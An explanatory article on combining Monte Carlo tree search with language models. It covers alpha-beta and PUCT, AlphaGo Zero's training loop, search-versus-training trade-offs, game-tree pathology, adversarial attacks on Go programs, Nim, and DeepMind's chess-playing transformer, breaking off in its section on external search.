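# Monte Carlo tree search with large language models: what lookahead adds and where it fails

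## What tree search does and what it needs from a language model

Tree search is a family of methods for choosing an action by examining what could follow from it. A program lists the possible actions, works out where each one leads, and repeats the process from there, building a tree of possible futures. It then takes the first step of the most promising branch. Computer scientists call this lookahead, and chess programs have relied on it since the 1950s. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples branches of the tree instead of exploring them all, in 2006 for the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later combined MCTS with neural networks in AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs that surpassed the best human players at Go and the best existing programs at chess.

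A large language model produces text with no explicit lookahead. Given a text, the neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An early mistake stays in the text, and whatever comes later builds on it. Researchers have therefore tried to add tree search, which helped make Go programs strong. How well this works depends on whether a writing task has the features that are built into a board game, above all a manageable list of moves and a clear result at the end.

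### Game trees and alpha-beta search

A game tree has the current position at its root. Each legal move, whether the player's or the opponent's, is a branch to a new position. The number of branches at a position is its branching factor. Most games are too large for a program to follow every branch to the end, so it usually stops at some depth and applies a scoring function to the positions it has reached.

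Suppose White has two moves, L and R, and Black has two replies to each. The scoring function rates the resulting positions from White's side as 5 and 3 after L, and 2 and 9 after R. White cannot count on the 9, because Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. That leaves White with 3 after L and 2 after R, so White should play L.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. It examines L first and finds that White can secure 3. It then turns to R and finds a reply worth 2. Black can choose that reply, so R can't be worth more than 2 to White, and the program skips the fourth position. Alpha is the score that the player to move has already secured, and beta is the ceiling that the opponent can enforce. In a full-sized tree, a skipped branch can hold millions of positions. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines positions. If it had scored the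 9 before the 2, it would have had to score all four.

Alpha-beta search suits a scoring function that runs quickly. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second with alpha-beta search, while AlphaZero examined 80 thousand with MCTS. AlphaZero's neural network took much longer to score a position than Stockfish's hand-built formula did, so AlphaZero had to be far more selective about which positions to score. Language models are slower still. Alpha-beta search also depends on an opponent whose best reply limits what a move is worth, and a model writing a proof or an essay has no opponent. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the MCTS used with language models as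 a one-player version of the original.

### Monte Carlo tree search and the PUCT rule

MCTS grows its tree one path at a time. Much of the work on language models starts from the version in AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out in 2017. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection. From the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score under a rule explained below, does the same at the next position, and goes on until it reaches one that it has not yet examined.
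2. Expansion. It adds that position's possible moves to the tree. A policy, which is a model that gives each possible action a probability, supplies a prior probability for each of them.
3. Evaluation. A value function, which is a model that estimates how well things will end from a given state, scores the new position. Early forms of MCTS had no such model. They played the game out with random or hasty moves and recorded who won, which is where the gambling name comes from.
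4. Backing up. The program carries the score back along the path to the root. At every branch on the way it adds one to the count of visits and updates the average score.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these rounds for each move of its training games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. With lookahead, the finished program was rated more than 2,000 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength than its network alone. After the last round, the program chooses its move by the number of visits because a high average can come from a single lucky evaluation. A branch gets hundreds of visits only if later evaluations are also good.

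The selection rule decides where the effort goes. AlphaZero's rule has the name PUCT, and it picks the action with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (1 + N(action))

Here Q is the average score of the evaluations so far beneath the action, and P is the prior probability the policy assigns to it. N(parent) is the number of visits to the current position, N(action) is the number of those visits that took the action, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours actions that have scored well so far, while the second favours actions with a high prior probability and few visits.

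In a position with 16 visits and c = 1, suppose move A has a prior of 0.8, 15 visits and an average of 0.45. Its bonus is 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.20, so its total is 0.65. Move B has a prior of 0.2, one visit and an average of 0.60. Its bonus is 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40, so its total is 1.00. The program visits B next, although the policy assigned A four times the prior probability.

Suppose the new evaluation under B is only 0.30. B's average falls to 0.45 and its bonus to about 0.27, but its total of 0.72 still beats A's 0.66, so the search visits B again. If that evaluation is also 0.30, B's average falls to 0.40 and its total to about 0.61. The search then returns to A, having needed only two more visits to find that B's first score was too high.

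An older rule, UCT, does not use the prior. Its exploration bonus is c × √(ln N(parent) / N(action)), which is infinite for an action with no visits, so the program must try every action once before it tries any action twice. This is feasible with 35 legal moves but not with tens of thousands of possible tokens, so a good prior matters even more in text than in Go.

### Turning text into a tree

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as tree search in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next piece of text to append, and the language model is the policy. This leaves open how long each piece should be, which greatly affects the size of the tree.

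| Setting | Options at each step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | about 10^124 |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | about 10^360 |
| Text, one token at a time | 32,000 | 500 | about 10^2,253 |
| Text, one sentence at a time, with 24 sampled options | 24 | 16 | about 10^22 |

The branching factors for the two games come from the first AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The third row assumes the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and a 500-token answer. The fourth row uses the widest and deepest tree that Ugadiarov and colleagues allowed in one of their experiments.

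The third row somewhat overstates the difficulty. At most points in a sentence, nearly all of the 32,000 tokens are absurd, and the model gives them almost no probability, much as a Go policy does with most legal moves. But the search still has to score the plausible ones. Chaffin (2022) pointed out that an ordinary discriminator (a model trained to judge text) scores one sequence at a time, so a program can practically consider only a few tokens at each step. A single token also rarely gives an evaluator much information, since a word like "therefore" doesn't show whether a proof is going well.

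Larger actions ease both problems. If an action is a sentence or a line of working, the tree is perhaps a dozen levels deep, and the evaluator has something it can assess. But there are vastly more possible sentences than tokens, so a program can't list them all. Instead, it samples a handful from the model and searches only those. If the model doesn't happen to produce a good step, that step is missing from the tree, and further searching won't recover it.

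*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a sensible compromise, in which a step is small enough for the model to generate varied and promising versions and big enough for it to judge their prospects. One of the paper's tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For example, one solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A step is one intermediate equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and three steps finish the puzzle.

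An action can also be a whole attempt. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes systems in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a revision of it. The search then looks for the best solution instead of the best path. Evaluation is easiest here because the evaluator always scores a finished answer, but a low score doesn't show which line is wrong.

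### What the search must have

A tree search can only choose among options that the policy proposes. Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters in the Game of 24 by splitting the work between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The search solved 74% of the puzzles when GPT-4 both proposed and judged the steps, and 64% when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's proposals. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps, the search solved 19% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 31% with GPT-4 as the judge, so a better judge only partly made up for poor proposals.

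The search also needs a way to find out what state an action leads to. In chess, the rules determine this exactly. When the model is only writing text, the next state is the old text plus the new piece. But when the text stands for an action in the world, such as pressing a button on a website, the program has to press the button and see what page appears, or rely on a prediction that may be wrong.

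Tree search also needs an evaluator to score partial or finished outputs. Some evaluators are verifiers, which check whether a finished answer is right. The rules of Go provide a perfect one at the end of the game because they determine the winner, and a proof checker is equally exact. Tests can check a program by running it, but a program that passes every test may still be wrong on other inputs. For most other tasks, researchers train a reward model, a network that predicts human preference or correctness. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution as well as its end. The option that takes the least effort is to have the language model score the outputs itself.

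Self-evaluation needs no training, but it has the same blind spots as the model. Yao and colleagues also ran their search on twenty small crosswords, with GPT-4 pruning any branch in which it judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. It sometimes rejected correct grids because they contained rare words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it treated as a typing error. Without pruning, results were worse overall, but the search found the correct solutions to three puzzles that the pruned version could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. A fallible evaluator can therefore improve results overall while still removing some correct solutions. It can also score bad outputs too highly, and strong selection on those scores then favours bad outputs, a problem known as over-optimisation.

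Finally, tree search needs a budget, which researchers count in visits, samples or generated tokens. A language model needs one pass through its network for every token of every sentence it proposes, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed one pass for each new position. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rounds of search as typical for mathematics, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 for a single move.

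A larger token budget does not guarantee a better result. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran an AlphaZero-style search on the Game of 24 with a small model they had trained for it. Average accuracy was 84.3% at two to four thousand tokens and 82.9% at four to six thousand. The drop is little more than the spread between their settings, but the larger budget should have raised accuracy. In the failed searches they inspected, PUCT had concentrated visits on a few branches and rarely visited the rest.

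To fix this, they used a fixed schedule called sequential halving at the root. With eight candidates and 24 rounds, each candidate gets one visit, the best four get two more each, the best two of those get four more each, and the search chooses the better of the two as its move. They also changed how the program adds randomness and how it selects deeper in the tree. This search reached 85.3% at the largest budget. The margin was again modest, but accuracy now rose as the budget increased.

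### The simpler methods it has to beat

Wei and colleagues note that studies of MCTS in mathematics and programming routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. This comparison makes tree search look better than it is, because greedy decoding produces one answer while a tree search may generate as much text as dozens of answers. Tree search should instead be compared with other ways of using the same amount of computation, and four of these come up repeatedly.

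The simplest way for a language model to use a large compute budget is to write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before its answer. The model can try an approach, check it, and start again within the same text, without an outside program to manage the alternatives.

Best-of-N generates N complete answers independently and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the evaluator is an exact verifier, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.04 and N = 100, that is 98%. In practice the success rate is lower because p differs from problem to problem. GPT-4 with ordinary chain of thought solved the Game of 24 in 4% of attempts. When Yao and colleagues drew a hundred attempts for each puzzle and counted it as solved if any one of them was correct, GPT-4 solved only 49% of the puzzles.

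They also found the reason, which is that about 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation. Independent sampling still generates the rest of a failed attempt, whereas a tree search can drop it after one step and use the compute on other attempts. Tree search helps most in cases like this, where an early choice is decisive and an evaluator can soon detect a bad one.

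Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no evaluator. The program samples many chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. This works when correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while errors scatter, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. It is also of little use when right answers can take many forms, as with essays or programs, because few of the samples will match. In the Game of 24, voting over a hundred samples solved 9% of the puzzles.

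Beam search is the oldest of the four and the closest to a tree search. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps only the most probable results. Suppose a sentence can begin with "The", at probability 0.6, or "A", at 0.4. The most probable next token has probability 0.4 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding chooses "The" and ends with a combined probability of 0.24. A beam of width two keeps both openings and finds the more probable pair, at 0.36.

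Beam search has no visit counts and never reopens a text it has dropped. Its more serious limit is that it looks for outputs to which the model assigns high probability, regardless of what users of a translation care about. DeepMind researchers pointed this out in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* and offered an alternative, an MCTS-based method guided by a chosen measure of quality.

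All four are easy to run, and best-of-N and majority voting can also generate all their samples in parallel, because no sample depends on another. A tree search must evaluate one round before it can choose the next path. Its accuracy advantage at equal compute must be large enough to justify this delay.

### From a forum question to Tree of Thoughts

The idea of combining MCTS with a GPT-style model dates to at least 2020, when a participant in an online forum asked how well MCTS would work for GPT. The participant said that GPT resembled AlphaGo's policy network, so it had no counterpart to the value network, and that it also had no equivalent of winning or losing on which to base evaluations. They suggested having people score drafts and finished pieces, then training the missing value function on those scores.

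Lookahead can help a language model when the goal is something other than predicting text. People who add search usually want a correct proof or a program that runs, rather than a better prediction of what an author would write next, and an evaluator for those goals provides information that the model's probabilities lack. Others in the discussion doubted that lookahead could help at all. They argued that GPT learns to predict the next token, and that a perfect predictor has already taken every likely continuation into account, so looking ahead would add nothing. That argument is sound only when the goal is prediction.

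An early essay, *Building AGI Using Language Models*, proposes a more ambitious plan, which is to ask the model what actions are possible in a situation, what each would lead to and how much reward would follow, and then run MCTS on its answers. The model would then serve as policy, simulator and evaluator, and an error in any of these roles would directly affect the search.

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) presented GPT-f, a working OpenAI system that already had an exact verifier. It proved theorems in Metamath, a formal language in which a short program can check every step. They compared theorem proving to Go because in both domains a machine can determine success and generate new training material without human help.

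GPT-f worked backwards from the theorem. For each open goal, the model proposed 32 possible steps, the checker discarded the invalid ones, and each valid step either closed the goal or replaced it with new ones. The program used best-first search, always working next on the goal it had reached through the most probable steps. Unlike MCTS, it kept no visit counts and backed up no averages. Polu and Sutskever then trained a value function to predict whether a goal would eventually be proved, and used its predictions to decide which goal to work on next. After two rounds of retraining on the program's own searches, a model with 700 million parameters proved 47.2% of a set of validation theorems, compared with 43.2% for the same model retrained only on its new proofs, with no value function. With a larger budget, the final version proved 56.2% of the test theorems, while the best earlier system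 had proved 21.2%. Much of that lead came from the language model and its training, since versions without a value function were already well ahead.

Yao and colleagues applied tree search to general-purpose models in 2023, with no training and no formal checker. They too left MCTS for later work. Their search for the Game of 24 was close to a beam search over equations: GPT-4 proposed next steps and labelled each as sure, maybe or impossible to finish, and the program kept the best five at each level. A hundred independent attempts per puzzle had solved 49% of the puzzles. The tree search solved 25 points more and generated somewhat fewer tokens per puzzle, about 5,500 against 6,700, but it cost more, at $0.74 against $0.47. The independent attempts benefited from an exact check on their answers, so the tree search's lead is a strong result despite the higher cost.

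The advantage has held up with MCTS proper. Ugadiarov and colleagues' AlphaZero-style search reached 84.3%, compared with 54.1% for best-of-32 using the same learned value function to choose the answer. Best-of-32 used about 2,500 tokens, in the same range as the search. The Game of 24 is almost ideal for search, though, because it has three short steps and a decisive first move. On 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test, a simple tree search by Yao and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 86 with chain of thought to 90.

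## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: how much search added to the network

In AlphaGo Zero, tree search found better moves during a game than the neural network chose alone, and during training it supplied the moves that the network learned to copy. The first effect is easy to measure because DeepMind could switch the search off and let the network play. The second is harder to isolate because the network's skill came from training on earlier searches.

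### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, in a tournament of Go programs. It played the move it gave the highest probability, as most chess-playing language models do, and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program, using MCTS with five seconds per move, reached 5,185.

An Elo gap is a prediction about win rates. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

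1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of games, rising to 91% at 400 points and 99% at 800. The table applies the formula to the bare network and the programs it played against.

| Opponent | Rating | Expected wins for the bare network |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 | 37 in 100 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 | 2 in 100 |
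| AlphaGo Master, which beat professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 in 211,000 |

The last two figures are extrapolations, since nobody played nearly that many games. The rating system calculates large gaps from results against players of intermediate strength. Silver and colleagues warned that ratings based only on programs playing one another are unrealistically high, so they included the matches against humans to anchor the scale. The formula did well on a smaller gap that they could test directly. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 in a match with longer thinking times.

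The top row shows that the bare network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also kept the search fixed and changed the network. A more modern architecture added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. The gain of about 2,100 points from search therefore applies to this particular network, and the same search with a weaker network would have played much worse.

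### Move 37

The best-known case of search overriding a policy comes from the earlier AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals rarely consider a shoulder hit that far from the edge. Google later reported that, based on AlphaGo's data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. Thore Graepel, one of the AlphaZero researchers, later used the move in an argument about language models.

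DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy on expert human games, so a move that humans almost never play started with a tiny prior. Under PUCT, a tiny prior delays the first visit to a move but doesn't rule the move out. If every move scored equally well, the rule would spread visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would get its first visit after about 10,000 rounds. After that, it can get more visits than any other move if it scores well. AlphaGo chose its moves by visit count, so move 37 must have gone through some version of this process.

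The same rule applies to the opponent's replies inside the tree. A strong reply with a very low prior may get few visits or none, so the program can play a move that allows it. Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move, which, according to Google, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. A low prior could explain why AlphaGo had not accounted for it.

### Visit counts as training targets

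The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from its own searches. Researchers call this approach expert iteration because a fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow search, the expert. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed a similar method for the board game Hex in the same year, 2017. AlphaGo Zero's training loop had four steps.

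1. Play. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, searching before each move. The program converted the visit counts into probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a game it picked moves at random in those proportions, which kept the games varied, and after that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that even a move the network rated as hopeless could get a visit.
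2. Score. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. The program stored every position with its visit proportions, π, and the final result, z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Train. DeepMind adjusted the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games so that its move probabilities, p, came closer to π and its value estimate, v, came closer to z.
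4. Test. Each new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network.

The training step minimises the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the visit proportions. The third is a small penalty on large network weights, θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

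To see why this improves the policy, suppose the network gives three moves prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search finds a problem with the first move and divides its 1,600 visits as 400, 1,120 and 80. The training target is each move's share of the visits, which is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. After training on many such positions, the network prefers moves like the second one without any search. The next search starts from that better guess and can use its visits on positions further down the tree, so its visit counts again provide a better target.

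A loop like this could also entrench mistakes, because a search with a bad value function produces bad targets. Go's rules help prevent this because they determine the true result of every finished game. The network's evaluations are noise at the start of training, but some searches late in a game reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Reliable values probably appear in these late positions first and spread to earlier ones over many rounds of training.

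To compare this with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. A policy that learns by copying a search can surpass the human players it would otherwise have learned from.

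### Trading training for search

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train the network or to search at each move. Jones studied this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using AlphaZero-style players for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. Hex takes little computation to play on small boards, so Jones could train many players of different strengths.

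Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling added about the same number of points. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the rate was the same on every board size, and Neumann and Gros later found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones suggested a simple explanation in which each player has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and whoever finds the better strategy wins. If one pool is twice as large as the other and quality is randomly distributed, the larger pool contains the best strategy two times out of three, which corresponds to about 120 Elo points per doubling.

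Training and search during play could each make up for less of the other. Jones trained the players with 64 nodes of search per move and then varied the number of nodes during play, so the resulting differences in strength came entirely from search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed some of these results and found that a smooth curve fitted to the results of smaller searches accurately predicted those of larger ones. Each node took only about four million arithmetic operations, a tiny fraction of what a training run takes.

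Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. But training is done only once, so a developer who expects the program to play millions of games has good reason to train more and search less.

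These experiments all gave the program the exact rules of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), had to learn its own model of what each action would lead to. The model predicts only what the search uses, such as rewards, values and likely actions, rather than the full screen or board. This let DeepMind apply the same method to Atari video games, where the program has no rules to search with. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games.

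In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick and colleagues removed or changed parts of MuZero to find out where planning helped. They report that in most of their environments, search was most useful during training, where it gave the policy better targets and produced more informative games to learn from. Shallow, simple planning often did as well as deep planning. When the trained program faced unfamiliar situations, adding search helped only slightly, and only if the learned model was highly accurate.

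This seems to conflict with the 2,100 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero during play. Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. Long, exact sequences of moves often decide Go games, and AlphaGo Zero could follow them without error because it had the rules. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning, in which case a good policy leaves little for search to add. Their results also suggest that errors in predicting what actions lead to can cancel most of the benefit of looking ahead.

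### Averaging errors or carrying them to the root

The value function also makes errors, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* argues that AlphaZero succeeded partly because of how MCTS handles them. MCTS averages the evaluations beneath a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search instead computes a minimax value, which is the evaluation of the single position reached by best play from both sides. If the evaluator has badly overrated or underrated a position, minimax may select that position because of the error and carry its score to the root.

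Suppose 100 positions are all worth 0, and an evaluator scores them with independent errors, typically about 0.1 in either direction. The average of the 100 scores will usually be within about 0.01 of the true value. The highest score will be around 0.25, and a player who picks that position will mistake the score for a real advantage. In a real game tree, the opponent picks the lowest scores at alternate levels, which offsets some of this error, but the search still selects extreme values.

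Averaging, however, can overrate a move that only one reply refutes. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, of which nine lose and one wins. If a win for the player making the move scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the average is 0.8, although the move loses against good play. MCTS gradually corrects this by visiting the strongest reply more often, which lowers the average, but a search with few visits may stop too early. This is a plausible reason why earlier chess programs using ordinary MCTS were, according to the AlphaZero paper, much weaker than those using alpha-beta.

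AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8 only partly supports the argument. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. DeepMind also varied the thinking time and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. But the two programs differed in evaluator and hardware as well as search. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. A clean test of averaging against minimax would give both searches the same evaluator and amount of computation.

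Minimax search can work well with neural networks, as Stockfish's later history shows. In 2020 its developers replaced most of its hand-built evaluation with a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, but kept alpha-beta search. Stockfish then won repeated computer championships against Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's design. The older programs Giraffe and DeepChess had already combined a neural network with alpha-beta and played at the level of international masters and grandmasters, though their slow speed was their main handicap.

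Alpha-beta programs also guard against the most damaging errors. Stockfish's evaluator is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move. The program first plays out the captures and checks in a small extra search and scores the position only once it is quiet. This removes many of the large errors before minimax can select them.

### When deeper search plays worse

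If minimax selects errors, searching deeper might lead to worse decisions. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl showed that it does in some simple mathematical games. Nau called this effect game-tree pathology.

A simple model of a game is enough to produce this effect. Each position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If 61.8% of positions at one level are won, the same proportion is won at every level above it.

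Now suppose that the evaluator misjudges 5% of the positions at the bottom of the tree, each independently of the others. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The search will score the lost position as a win if the evaluator misjudges either one, which happens 9.75% of the time. In 76% of won positions, only one move wins, so one misjudgement is usually enough to hide the win. As these errors pass up the tree, the overall error rate rises from 5% to about 7% after two levels, 11% after four and 20% after eight. A player using this search would do better to evaluate only the positions right after its own move.

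Chess programs, by contrast, generally play better with more time. The model leaves out several features of real games that help explain this. Neighbouring positions in chess usually have similar values, because a player who is a rook ahead will most often still be a rook ahead after the next move. Some lines also end early in checkmate, which the program can score exactly. And an evaluator often becomes more accurate as a game goes on and less is left undecided.

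Averaging has an advantage over minimax when evaluation errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax tends to select the most extreme ones. When neighbouring positions share the same error, minimax has fewer extreme scores to select, but averaging no longer reduces the error. A hundred evaluations that are all too high by 0.3 have an average that is too high by 0.3. MCTS therefore offers little protection when the network misjudges a whole region of the tree in the same way.

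### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

AlphaGo Zero's skills were uneven even as it reached superhuman strength. A ladder is a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn about it in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, long after subtler ideas. Researchers later found a much more serious gap in KataGo, a free program by David Wu that learns from self-play in a similar way and can beat the best human players.

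In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the most successful attack, the program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo's network treats as safe. The program slowly surrounds the group, and KataGo does nothing to save it until the capture is unavoidable.

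The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it from the recorded games and beat the programs consistently without computer help.

KataGo's search failed to prevent these losses because its network gives the wrong value to nearly every position in which the ring is still on the board, and averaging those values doesn't remove the error. The search can detect the danger only by following a line until the ring is captured and the network's estimate drops. If the capture is many moves away and the network gives the attacking moves low priors, this may take an enormous number of visits. More search therefore helps much less with this kind of error than with an ordinary tactical oversight.

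Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core vulnerability either. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried further defences, including a different network architecture and repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, usually with another variation on the ring. Self-play seems a poor way to find such weaknesses, because neither copy has learned to exploit a position that both misjudge.

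### A children's game that self-play does not master

Nim shows a different limit, because the network has trouble learning the basic principle of the game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have had a complete solution since 1901. A player applies it by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every column even.

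For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1. The heaps are then 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column.

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and describe the results in *Impartial Games* (2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026. The program struggled to learn the game as the number of heaps grew, and adjusting the training settings barely helped. The underlying difficulty is parity, or telling odd from even. A single counter can decide whether a Nim position is won or lost, so partial knowledge of the position is almost useless, whereas a chess network that ignores one pawn can usually still judge fairly well who is winning.

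Zhou and Riis argue that parity is not the only problem, because errors also compound during self-play. Expert iteration needs the search to be somewhat better than the network, so that each round produces a better target. If the value function is close to guessing, the search gets no useful guidance until it reaches the end of the game, which is too far away when there are many heaps. The visit counts are then hardly better than the priors, and the network has little to learn from them. They suggest that even a small amount of noise can break the cycle of improvement.

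A program with this weakness can still appear strong, so good results against ordinary opponents don't prove that a program has learned the rule that decides the game. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis described self-play programs that became competitive at Nim but still missed the best move in many positions.

Riis has since found that a small change to the network's input, adding the previous position, makes the problem easier. *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, compares networks with and without this addition. The network that receives only the current position stays close to chance, while the other can learn to respond to whatever has just changed. If the heaps are 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2, the change from 101 to 010 in binary flips all three columns. The right reply flips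 the same three columns in another heap, which turns the 4 into a 3. The network can find this reply without counting across all the heaps, as long as each column had an even number of 1s before the opponent moved.

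## Chess-playing language models: search outside and inside the model

AlphaZero's search used exact rules to work out where each move led, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A later DeepMind project tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could supply everything the search needs by writing text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of giving such a model lookahead. In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and calls the model at each new position. In internal search, the model writes a search tree as one long text that ends with its move.

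### One model as policy, value function and board

Schultz and colleagues call their model MAV, for multi-action-value. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but its training text was only games, so it can't hold a conversation. The text covered 3.1 billion chess positions, as well as positions from Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, which is chess with the pieces' starting squares shuffled.

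In the fullest form of the task, the model receives a position, written with one token per square, and a move. It then writes three things:

1. The position after the move, which makes the model a simulator of the board.
2. The legal moves in that position, each with an estimated chance of winning, which makes it a value function. If the game is over, it writes the result instead.
3. The best move.

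The winning chances in the training text came from game engines, with Stockfish supplying those for chess. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Schultz and colleagues converted a score of c centipawns into a percentage with the formula

Win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

On MAV's scale, a lead of one pawn is a win probability of 59%, and a lead of five pawns is 86%. MAV divides this scale into 64 bands, each with its own token, so it can estimate a value by predicting one more token. It assigns a probability to every band, and the search uses the probability-weighted average. In a level position, a draw may be the most probable result of many moves, but the average still separates those with better winning chances. Without any search, averaging instead of taking the most probable band raised MAV's chess rating from 2,875 to 2,923.

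The policy comes from the same values. The search program turns the values of the five best moves into probabilities that strongly favour the highest, then spreads 5% of the total evenly over all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets a prior probability of 1 in 600, so a search of 100 rounds is unlikely to visit it.

### External search

In each round, the program uses the PUCT rule to select moves until it reaches a new one, then gives the model that move and the position before it. In a single call, the model returns the new position, its legal moves and their values. The program takes the highest value as the position's score and passes it back up the tree. For chess, no outside program checks the rules during the search.

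This makes the search vulnerable to errors in the model's own board. If a reply breaks the required format, the program gives that branch a score of minus infinity and avoids it. But a correctly formatted reply that puts a piece on the wrong square passes this check.

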